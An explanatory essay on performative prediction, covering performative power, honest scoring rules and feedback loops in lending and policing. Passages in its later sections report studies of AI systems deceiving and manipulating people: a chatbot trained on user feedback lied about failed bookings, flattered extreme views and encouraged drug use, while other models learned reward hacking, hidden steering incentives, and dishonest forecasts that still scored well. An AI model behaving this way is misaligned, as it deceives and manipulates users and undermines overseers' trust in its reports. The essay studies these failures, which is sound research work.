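# Performative power: how firms and agencies can steer people through prediction systems, and who answers for it

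## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative when it influences the thing it predicts. When a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service forecasts a jam on one road, drivers choose another and the road empties. When a bank's model rates a loan applicant as a high risk, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments raise the chance of default.

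The video and credit predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning they make the predicted outcome more likely, while the traffic forecast is self-negating, meaning it makes the predicted outcome less likely. The firm or public agency that chooses such a system (its operator) can therefore change what people do as well as predict it. Computer scientists call the extent of this ability performative power. The concept is recent but grew out of a much older dispute among economists over whether anyone can correctly forecast an event that the forecast itself will affect.

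### Can a public forecast come true?

In the 1920s many economists hoped to chart the course of the economy with new statistical methods. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") that better statistics would not be enough. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history of the subject with his argument. Unlike a weather forecast, an economic forecast that carries authority changes the outcome, because people act on it. The forecaster can try to allow for this reaction, but people will then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this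 out too, which makes Dover look safe again.

Two papers published in 1954 gave a formal reply. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster keeps secret and which change nothing. Both papers showed that at least one prediction will still come true after it is published if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, without sudden jumps.

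The proof for a single outcome needs only school calculus. Scale the outcome to lie between 0 and 1, and write R(ŷ) for the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes ŷ. The forecast comes true if the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero. The gap is at least zero at ŷ = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and at most zero at ŷ = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. If R is continuous, the gap is too, and a continuous quantity cannot change sign without passing through zero, so at least one forecast comes true. The proof for several outcomes at once uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead.

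Suppose a town has two roads and a traffic service publishes the share of drivers it expects on the main one. Drivers dislike crowds, so when the service publishes a share p, a share 1 − p takes the main road. If it forecasts 80%, it gets 20%, and if it then corrects the forecast to 20%, it gets 80%. The corrections never settle, as Morgenstern feared, yet a forecast of 50% would have been correct at once. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the 1954 theorem as a claim that forecasters reach a correct forecast through a converging series of corrections. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this an "admittedly tempting mistake". Their theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, whether or not any series of corrections leads to it.

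Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find that forecast, the forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast, since a half-believed forecast has a different correct value from a fully believed one. Grunberg and Modigliani had concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction were those of private prediction, that is, of understanding the economy in the first place. Palacio-Vera's model supports this conclusion only where many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a jam. Where everyone copies everyone else, as in a bank run, a public forecast can come true even if no correct private forecast was available, and the forecaster's credibility becomes what matters.

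The existence result also does not carry over to every economic setting. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies a model of a whole economy trading under uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 theorem therefore refutes the claim that public forecasts must always fail, but it does not establish how often a forecaster could succeed.

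### Performative prediction

Machine learning developed separately from this debate. Its standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source that no model can affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption and kept the rest of the theory.

A model in their framework is a rule with adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes a person's features, such as income and payment history, and returns a prediction of an outcome, such as default. A loss function ℓ scores the model's error on one case, z, which consists of a person's features and outcome. The average loss over a distribution of cases D is the model's risk, Risk(θ, D). Ordinary machine learning looks for the θ with the lowest risk on a fixed D. Perdomo and colleagues replaced D with a distribution map, D(θ), a function from each model to the data that its deployment brings about.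 The performative risk of a model is its average loss on those data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters now appear twice in the performative risk, because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the cases used to judge them. A model can therefore have a low performative risk either by fitting people as they are or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Unlike the 1954 theorem, the framework covers many individual predictions that change many individual lives. Simon and his contemporaries had in mind one central forecast of one aggregate outcome. Individual predictions can change people's features as well as their outcomes. For example, the bank's interest rates affect who defaults, and applicants who know that a model is judging them may alter their payment patterns to get a better score. Researchers study this response as strategic classification. In *Dissecting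 Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that performativity resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They add that performativity is broader, because drivers who follow a navigation service shift the traffic without trying to game anything.

Perdomo and colleagues defined two senses in which a model can be good. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ_PS has itself produced:

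θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error after deployment, when each rival is judged on the data that the rival would produce:

θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

A hypothetical bank shows how far apart stable and optimal models can be. It gives all its borrowers the same predicted probability of default, p, and sets its interest rate accordingly. A tenth of borrowers would default even at the lowest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a percentage point of actual default, so the default rate is 0.1 + 0.5p. The bank measures its error as the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. If it predicts 20%, then 20% default. The prediction matches the default rate it produces, so the model is stable, and its average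 squared error is 0.16. If the bank predicts 0% instead, only 10% default. The prediction is now too low, but outcomes vary less when fewer borrowers default, and the average error falls to 0.10, the lowest that any single prediction can reach. This optimal model is not stable, because an analyst who fitted a new model to its data would see 10% of borrowers defaulting and raise the prediction.

Operators can check stability by collecting cases under the current model, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether it improves on the current one. They cannot check optimality this way, because data produced under one model do not generally show what would have happened under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The bank in the example could stay at 20% for years with impeccable statistics and never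 learn that a different model would have halved its defaults.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Operators deal with shifting data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit a new model to the data and deploy that. In Perdomo and colleagues' analysis, whether this process converges depends on three quantities.

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the operator changes the parameters by some distance, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε times that distance. (The movement of a distribution here is its Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the cases to turn the old distribution into the new.) The quantity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best value, so a large γ means that the data pin the best model down firmly. The quantity β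 measures how much a change in a case can alter the slope of the loss, and so how hard a shift in the data can pull on the parameters. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Suppose that two deployed models differ by a distance d. The data they lead to then differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, this change moves its lowest point by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable one by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks geometrically.

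With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the bound is ε < 1. In the bank example, ε is 0.5. A bank that predicts 10% sees 15% default, retrains to predict 15%, sees 17.5% default, and closes half the remaining distance to 20% each time it retrains. In the two-road example, ε is exactly 1, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 20% and 80% forever, although a forecast of 50% would be stable. Perdomo and colleagues showed that convergence can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions is missing. Even where the theorem applies, the stable model it guarantees may not be optimal, and in the bank's case retraining moves steadily away from the optimal model.

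*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to make accurate self-influencing predictions without assuming continuity. It considers predictions that affect outcomes but not features, and allows outcomes to jump at the slightest change in the forecast, so long as they stay within limits. An operator that may randomise its predictions can always find calibrated ones efficiently. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people assigned a 30% risk turn out to have the outcome, and Perdomo's version can also require this within many subgroups. The method uses algorithms that stay calibrated even when an adversary picks the outcomes, so it can handle people whose reactions defeat the forecast.

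This is the strongest reply yet to Morgenstern, but Perdomo also shows that it may be worth little. A perfectly calibrated predictor can have the highest performative risk of any available predictor. In the simplest case, the forecast is wholly self-fulfilling, so forecasting a probability of p makes the probability p. A forecast of 50% is then exactly calibrated but as uninformative as a coin toss, while forecasts of 0% and 100% are never wrong. If the event is default, everyone repays under a forecast of 0% and everyone defaults under a forecast of 100%, and an operator that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the first.

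### Austin, MacKenzie and Hacking

The word "performative" comes from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that carry out an action, such as "I promise" or "I bet you sixpence." Austin later gave up the sharp line between such utterances and statements of fact, because stating something is also an act. Ortmann recounts in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?* that Austin then separated what a speaker does in saying something from the effects the speaker brings about by saying it. Threatening someone is an act, and the alarm it causes is an effect. Performative prediction concerns only effects. A credit score of 20% leads to defaults through an interest rate, a monthly bill and a borrower's bank balance, but it is not itself a default in the way that saying "I promise" is itself a promise.

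Sociologists had already extended the word in this way. Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie argued that economic theories help to make the markets they describe. MacKenzie distinguished three kinds of performativity. In generic performativity, people in the economy use a theory. In effective performativity, that use affects economic processes. In "Barnesian" performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, it makes the economy more like the theory. The standard example is the Black–Scholes–Merton model for pricing options. Traders began using it in the 1970s, and MacKenzie argues that this helped to move prices towards the model's. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that all this is ordinary causation, which Austin's term only obscures. Guala (2016) defends the use of the term, arguing that performative utterances work mainly by coordinating what people believe, and that an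 option-pricing model does the same when every trader uses it.

That quarrel matters little for predictive models, because Perdomo and colleagues made the causal reading part of their definition. In MacKenzie's cases, a theory such as option pricing spreads through a profession over years, whereas a credit model acts on one applicant at a time and its operator can replace it overnight. Barnesian performativity also covers only theories that become more accurate with use, so MacKenzie needed a separate term, counterperformativity, for theories that become less accurate. A distribution map covers both, along with changes that don't affect a model's accuracy.

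The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking gave the name "looping effects" to a related process in the classification of people. For example, psychiatrists define a disorder, and people diagnosed with it come to understand themselves through the diagnosis and behave differently, until the psychiatrists have to revise the definition. In performative prediction, "default" keeps the same meaning after deployment, and only the default rate changes. The effect also need not depend on people's understanding of the label, as Hacking's loops typically do. A borrower can default under a high interest rate without ever having heard of the score behind it.

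### Where the field stands

Research on performative prediction has grown quickly since 2020. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works selected from the 724 results of a literature search in May 2025. Its running examples come from hospitals. A model that flags patients likely to return soon after discharge prompts extra care, which keeps some of them from returning. A model that predicts death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. When predictions are compared with outcomes, the helpful model looks inaccurate and the harmful one looks excellent, so an operator that audits its models this way could draw the wrong conclusion about both.

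Technical work has made the most progress on stability. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort methods by how much the operator knows about its distribution map. An operator that can simulate how people will respond can train a nearly optimal model before deployment. One that knows less has to learn from the people its models affect, and may have to explore the whole map to find an optimal model. Simple step-by-step improvement is sure to find the optimum only if the overall performative risk is convex, so that it has no local minima worse than the global one. This is a much stronger assumption than those behind the retraining theorem.

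The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of how often it has been deployed or what came before. This assumption fails for borrowers with an old default on their record, and researchers have built versions in which the past matters. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on years of work with government agencies and go further, rejecting the search for equilibrium. When a prosecutor's office ranks cases by a score, the ranking changes which witnesses its staff interview and which evidence they analyse, and so changes the cases themselves. They want institutions to keep comparing what such a system does with the practice it replaced for as long as the system runs.

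## Learning patterns and steering people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, use one line of algebra to separate the two routes to a low performative risk, fitting people as they are and steering them. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a model that might replace it. The performative risk of θ is then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the error that the new model would make if nobody reacted to it. Operators can measure this error on records they already hold, and they lower it by learning. The difference in square brackets is the change in error caused by people's reactions. Operators lower it by steering, and they generally cannot determine its size from past records.

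The equation holds for any two models and any population because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it a tautology, but it is still useful. If people ignore the model, the bracket is zero and the equation describes only ordinary machine learning. The bracket is negative if people have become easier for the new model to predict, and positive if their reaction has increased the model's error.

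### A lender with one forecast

Suppose a lender, like the bank in the previous section, announces one default probability θ for all its borrowers and measures its error by squared difference. Its borrowers start from a higher risk than the bank's, so a share 0.3 + 0.5θ of them default.

Suppose the lender first announces 0 and 30% of borrowers default. When it retrains and announces 0.3, 45% default. It next announces 0.45, then 0.525, and eventually settles at the stable point of 0.6, where the average loss is 0.24.

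To find the forecast with the least error, the lender has to count its own effect. The borrowers who default each cost it (1 − θ)², and those who repay each cost it θ²:

PR(θ) = (0.3 + 0.5θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.7 − 0.5θ)θ² = 0.3 − 0.1θ

The higher powers of θ cancel, so the loss falls in a straight line as θ rises. The lender therefore minimizes its loss by announcing 1, a prediction that every borrower is certain to default. Then 80% of them default, and the loss is 0.20.

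The identity shows where the improvement comes from. On the data that the 60% forecast produces, a forecast of 1 is right for the 60% who default and as wrong as possible for the 40% who repay, so Risk(1, D(0.6)) is 0.40. The current forecast scores 0.24 on the same data, so an analyst who tested both on past records would reject the forecast of 1. But once the lender deploys the forecast of 1, more borrowers default and its loss falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The steering term is therefore −0.20, which outweighs the 0.16 increase in loss from fitting the present borrowers less well.

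A second way of dividing the loss explains why the false forecast scores better. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) writes the expected squared error of a forecast f as (p − f)² + p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second term measures how unpredictable the individual cases are, and it remains even when f equals p.

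| Announced probability | Default rate | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Borrowers' outcomes are more uniform when 80% default than when 60% do, and that uniformity improves the lender's accuracy more than announcing the truth would. A lender whose only goal is accuracy should therefore announce something untrue that pushes another fifth of its borrowers into default.

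The harm depends on the starting risk. If a share a + 0.5θ of borrowers default, where a is the starting risk and θ is the announced prediction, the performative risk is a + (0.5 − 2a)θ. This rises with θ when a is below 0.25 and falls when a is above it. Two lenders with the same objective and the same influence over their borrowers, but with starting risks of 24% and 26%, would therefore steer in opposite directions. The first would announce that nobody will default, and the second would announce that everybody will.

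An operator can also change people without gaining from it. When the lender first retrained, from 0 to 0.3, its past records implied a loss of 0.21, but the actual loss was 0.27. The difference, +0.06, is the steering term. The lender retrained without accounting for how this would change borrowers, and in this round the change increased its loss.

### Making predictions come true

The lender's forecast affects borrowers directly, through the interest rate. Platforms can use other means, such as notifications, rankings and discounts, to push people to do what the platform has already predicted. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) analyses this strategy for platforms that sell predictions to other firms.

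In a fictitious example, a ride-sharing platform wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurer, and the two firms agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The platform predicts this figure for the coming week for a sample of drivers and shares the predictions with the insurer. During the week, it sends each driver more or fewer notifications to bring their app use closer to the prediction. At the end of the week, the insurer sees that the predictions match the outcomes well and buys scores for other drivers. But the platform has made the drivers with high scores more dangerous, which is against the insurer's interests.

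Shmueli and Tafti divide the expected squared error of such a manipulated prediction into three parts:

noise + (average push + bias)² + variance

Bias is the gap between how people would behave on average without the platform's push and what the model predicts on average. The push is the average change in behavior that the platform causes. Variance comes from training the model on too little data. Suppose the model predicts 24 minutes of app use a day for drivers who average 20. A push of four extra minutes cancels the bias, and any push of less than eight reduces it. The platform can also reduce the noise by making drivers behave more alike. It cannot remove the variance by changing how drivers behave, so the strategy works best for a model trained on a lot of data, even if the model is crude.

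The insurer would find this hard to detect. Firms often check a product with an A/B test, in which they split users at random into two groups and treat each differently. A random split spreads the manipulated drivers evenly across both groups, so the manipulation cancels out of the comparison. The insurer would notice only later, when the scores it had bought for other drivers turned out worse than those in the demonstration.

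Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study the general form of this trap. They ask how well a model's results on a sample, such as the current users of an app, carry over to everyone who might use the app when both groups react to the model's predictions. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population defies them. Their bounds imply that the more an operator's predictions change the world, the less the operator can learn from it.

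Shmueli and Tafti argue that platforms have the motive and the tools to do this, and that it could happen without a plan, but they offer no evidence that any platform has done it. Many platforms choose notifications and recommendations by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. If a team rewards the software for small prediction errors, the software will push people towards the predictions, whether the team chose that reward "maliciously, myopically, or even erroneously".

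### Why honest forecasts stop paying

The lender's problem can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule, so replacing squared error with another such rule would not rule it out. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they can expect any other report to score worse. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper. But the theory assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. When it does, no strictly proper rule guarantees that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe.

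Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) showed that, for yes-or-no events, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved a more general result, motivated by "oracle" AI, a proposed kind of safe system that would only answer questions. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which exactly one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores better. If the forecast's influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts that treat some outcome as impossible.

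To see why, suppose the lender raises its honest forecast of 60% to 61%. Defaults rise to 60.5%, so the forecast is now wrong by half a percentage point, which adds 0.000025 to the loss. But borrowers have become slightly more predictable, which subtracts 0.001025, about forty times as much. A small lie always adds very little inaccuracy penalty, because that penalty is at its minimum at the honest forecast. The gain from moving people has no such minimum there, so it can outweigh the penalty. The honest forecast gives the lowest loss only if a small change in it happens to leave the outcome's predictability unchanged.

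The more a forecast moves the outcome, the less accurate the best-scoring forecast can be. With squared error and two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the best-scoring forecast can miss the true probability by at most half the forecast's influence. Each point added to the lender's forecast raises the probability of default by half a point, so the forecast could be wrong by up to 25 percentage points, and it is wrong by 20. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly drawn influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that followed was 0.10, and in a quarter of them it was above 0.138. The simulations used toy worlds with linear effects, so these figures are only a first indication of scale.

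Better scoring rules can help only up to a point. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously with the probability, so a human expert might earn a fortune for precision near two-thirds and pennies near one-half. They also proved that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. For three or more outcomes, no such rule exists, and some dishonesty will always be rewarded.

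Boeken and colleagues instead propose to stop rewarding predictability. Their method estimates how unpredictable the outcomes were and subtracts that amount from the loss, leaving only the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. In the table above, the lender's loss would then be 0 for announcing 60% and 0.04 for announcing 100%, so the honest forecast would have the lower loss. The method needs several outcomes for each forecast, since the spread can't be estimated from a single default or repayment.

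They also consider asking for conditional forecasts, such as the default rate at each possible interest rate. If the forecast affects borrowers only through the interest rate, the answer for a given rate no longer depends on what the lender announces, so a correct answer always exists. But forecasters can still gain by lying. Suppose traffic is hard to predict on one road and easy to predict on another. A forecaster can announce a terrible jam on the first road so that everyone takes the second. The forecaster can then predict the traffic on the second road perfectly, and nobody finds out that the forecast of a jam was false.

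Repeated retraining avoids the problem, because each new forecast is fitted to outcomes that have already happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in pure forecasting of this kind, a stable forecast is also an honest one, and vice versa. The comparison with echo chambers leaves out this advantage of stability. But honesty does not guarantee a good outcome. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each produce a matching chance of a run. Retraining leads to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above. The expected squared error is 0.09 in both cases, so the accuracy figures don't show that the 90% result is a disaster.

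### Steering that nobody intended

Ordinary retraining changes people's behavior but doesn't optimize for the gains from changing it, so the lender's retraining stops at 60% instead of reaching 100%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) links stability to a wide class of algorithms that update after every case, even when the data depend on the whole history of past models, as when a music platform shapes its listeners' tastes over years. This might seem to imply that a system steers people for gain only if someone designs it to.

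Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this assumption in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if an algorithm would do better by behaving a certain way but its training never leads it to do so. They asked whether a routine change to the training could lead the algorithm to act on a hidden incentive while the measure of success stayed the same.

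Their simplest test is a prediction problem with two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the algorithm predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round, so a deliberate error now makes the task easier later. An algorithm trained the standard way, which adjusts predictions only to reduce the current error, kept predicting zero.

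Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving models often made the deliberate error. Models that happened to predict above 0.5 had an easier task, so they scored better and were copied more often, even though no single training step was designed to produce the error.

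A lender could do the same with its branches. If each branch announced its own estimate of borrowers' default probability, and head office regularly told the least accurate branches to copy the most accurate, the firm would drift towards announcing 100%, even if nobody there knew why high forecasts were more accurate.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point now and takes away a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the program to value only the present reward, so it should always defect. With population-based training, it often cooperated, which raised future rewards that it was set to ignore. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, uses no population, but in three of five runs it also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.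 A program that cooperated in one round had usually cooperated in the round before, so cooperation tended to coincide with good rewards, and Q-learning wrongly attributed those rewards to the current move.

They also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article on a topic always increased their interest in that topic, and readers came back more often if they liked what they saw at the top of the page. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained this way shifted their audience more than equally accurate ones trained normally, while among less accurate recommenders they shifted it less.

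Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of influence into all three settings, so the experiments do not measure how easily real readers change. The experiments do show that an engineer can turn a system that just learns into one that steers by changing only the tuning method. As a remedy, the researchers tried rotating the models among separate copies of the environment, so that no model stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked well in the two simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

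A recommender that optimises for long-term results has such an incentive even without an evolutionary contest, because influencing users' future behaviour already counts towards its objective. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that such a system gains from shifting users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They propose predicting these shifts before deployment, using a model of users trained on past interactions, and penalising a recommender that moves people outside a range its designers consider safe. One option is to define that range by how people's tastes would have changed without the recommender. In simulations, their model predicted users' reactions to new recommenders well.

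### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Language models are a newer test case because developers can train them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to please these users. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, told others that a failed booking had succeeded, and agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

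Much of this is learning in the sense of the identity, because the chatbot detected accurately what people were already like, though it used this harmfully. In the therapy conversations, some simulated users were already inclined to reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned during training to recognise them from hints about their character, and it gave everyone else sound advice.

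In another setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as smoking for the first time, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which steered many more users into going ahead and improved its feedback. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real users.

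Their attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. When they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of travelling. The trained models often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. All of these are several generations old and much smaller than today's leading systems. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to increase the harm, although one would expect steering to earn the most reward there.

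In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a chatbot wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and a reward model, a program trained to imitate human preferences, graded them. When the chatbot was trained on this reward alone, its grades kept rising, while its performance on a separate benchmark improved at first and then declined. It had learned habits that the reward model overrated, such as asking several questions at once. This shows that chatbots trained with current methods still learn to exploit a flawed reward model over several turns. It is not evidence of steering, because the chatbot raised its grades by exploiting the flaws of a fixed reward model and did not need to change the patient.

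### Steering through A/B tests

Operators can also steer people deliberately. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes two cases that may involve the same algorithm. In one, a shop's recommender happens to learn that changing customers' tastes increases sales. In the other, a company or individual uses such a system to manipulate people for money or political ends.

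The usual tool for deliberate steering is the A/B test. Hardt and colleagues distinguish operators that choose a model by its fit to historical data from those that choose it by what happens after deployment. The second kind can learn what happens from randomised experiments or from an explicit model of how people respond. With an experiment, the operator doesn't need to understand the response. The lender could announce 60% to a random half of its borrowers and 100% to the other half, then compare the losses, which would be 0.24 and 0.20. One round would lead it to the 100% forecast, which it would never have reached by retraining.

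The same procedure works for any objective. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a video platform that profits when its audience is easy to predict and to sell to advertisers. It could reward creators for making videos like their previous ones, or recommend addictive videos to viewers, and keep whichever change brought in more revenue.

An operator can't tell from an A/B test alone that it is steering people. The test measures the total effect of the new model, and an improvement can come from learning, steering or both. Population-based training in effect automates a series of such comparisons, and in Krueger and colleagues' experiments it selected for influence without anyone looking for it.

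But an operator that has run the test can use its data to separate learning from steering. The control group was subject to the old model, so scoring the new model on that group's records gives Risk(θ, D(φ)). Scoring it on the group that was subject to the new model gives Risk(θ, D(θ)). For the lender, the forecast of 100% has a loss of 0.40 among borrowers who were offered the old rate and 0.20 among those who were offered the new one, and the difference is the steering term. The calculation assumes that the groups do not influence each other, and a short test will miss changes that build up slowly. It adds almost no expense to the test. A lender that skips it and looks only at the totals will adopt the forecast of 100% and may wrongly credit the lower loss to better learning.

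## Feedback loops in deployed systems

A lender's model may help to cause some of the loan defaults in the data used to train the lender's next model. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data that it or its successor learns from. A loop can make a mistaken system look right either by changing what happens, as in the lender's case, or by changing only what the operator sees. A bank that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so its records cannot show that the rejection was a mistake.

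### Where a decision re-enters the system

A typical decision system draws people from a population, measures their features, predicts an outcome and makes a decision. Later it adds the outcomes it observes to its training data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of this process that the decision affects.

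| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system or applies to it | A voice assistant misunderstands non-native speakers, who stop using it, so it collects even less of their speech |
| Individual | What people are really like | A news recommender shifts its readers' political opinions |
| Feature | What the system observes about people | A borrower repays a loan and gets a higher credit score |
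| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer sees how well people work only if it hires them |
| Outcome | The outcome that the system predicts | A high interest rate causes a borrower to default |
| Adversarial | People's features or real qualities, through their strategic response | Loan applicants open extra credit lines to look more reliable |

Adversarial loops are individual or feature loops in which people respond strategically, as in strategic classification. Suppose a college publishes its admission rule. If applicants study harder and become better prepared, this is an individual loop, because the applicants themselves change. If they only practise for the entrance test, it is a feature loop, because only their scores change, which makes the scores less informative about them.

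Several loops can run at once. A bank's decisions can affect who applies, applicants' ability to repay, their credit scores, whether they default, and whose repayments the bank observes. These loops need different remedies. Granting a few loans at random would show the bank whether the applicants it normally rejects repay their loans, but it would not prevent the defaults that high interest rates cause. Pagan and colleagues checked their classification against 24 papers, so it covers the loops that researchers have studied and does not indicate how common each one is.

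### Two districts and one police officer

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) built a simple mathematical model of it in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Each day, one officer visits one of two districts, A or B, and records crime only there. The software picks the district at random, with each district's probability equal to its share of all crimes recorded so far. The model assumes that the officer is unbiased and that patrols don't affect the amount of crime.

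Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, and the records start with one crime in each.

1. Each district has a 50% chance of the first visit. The officer happens to go to A and finds a crime, so the records now stand at 2 to 1.
2. District A now has a two-thirds chance of the next visit. It is therefore twice as likely as B to produce the next record, although crime is equal.
3. If the next record does come from A, the count is 3 to 1 and A's chance of a visit rises to 75%.
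4. As records pile up, each new one changes the odds less. After 300 records, one more shifts them by at most a third of a percentage point, and the split barely moves.

The gap in recorded crimes keeps growing, but both districts continue to get patrols. When A has two-thirds of the records, it produces on average two-thirds of the new ones, so its share tends to stay near the level that chance set early on. Ensign and colleagues show that the final split is random, with odds that depend only on the starting records. If each district starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely, and half the time one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If the records start at 60 crimes to 40, perhaps because police used to patrol A more heavily, the split will probably stay near 60 to 40. Collecting more data this way does not correct the split, whereas choosing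 the district by coin toss would eventually show that the two have equal crime rates.

Even a small real difference in crime between two districts grows into a large difference in patrols. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4% of the visits. If visits start out equal, B produces 52.4% of the new records. Once B has 52.4% of the visits, it produces 54.8% of the new records, and at 90% of the visits it produces 91%. Because B's share of new records always exceeds its share of visits, its share of visits keeps rising until the officer stops going to A.

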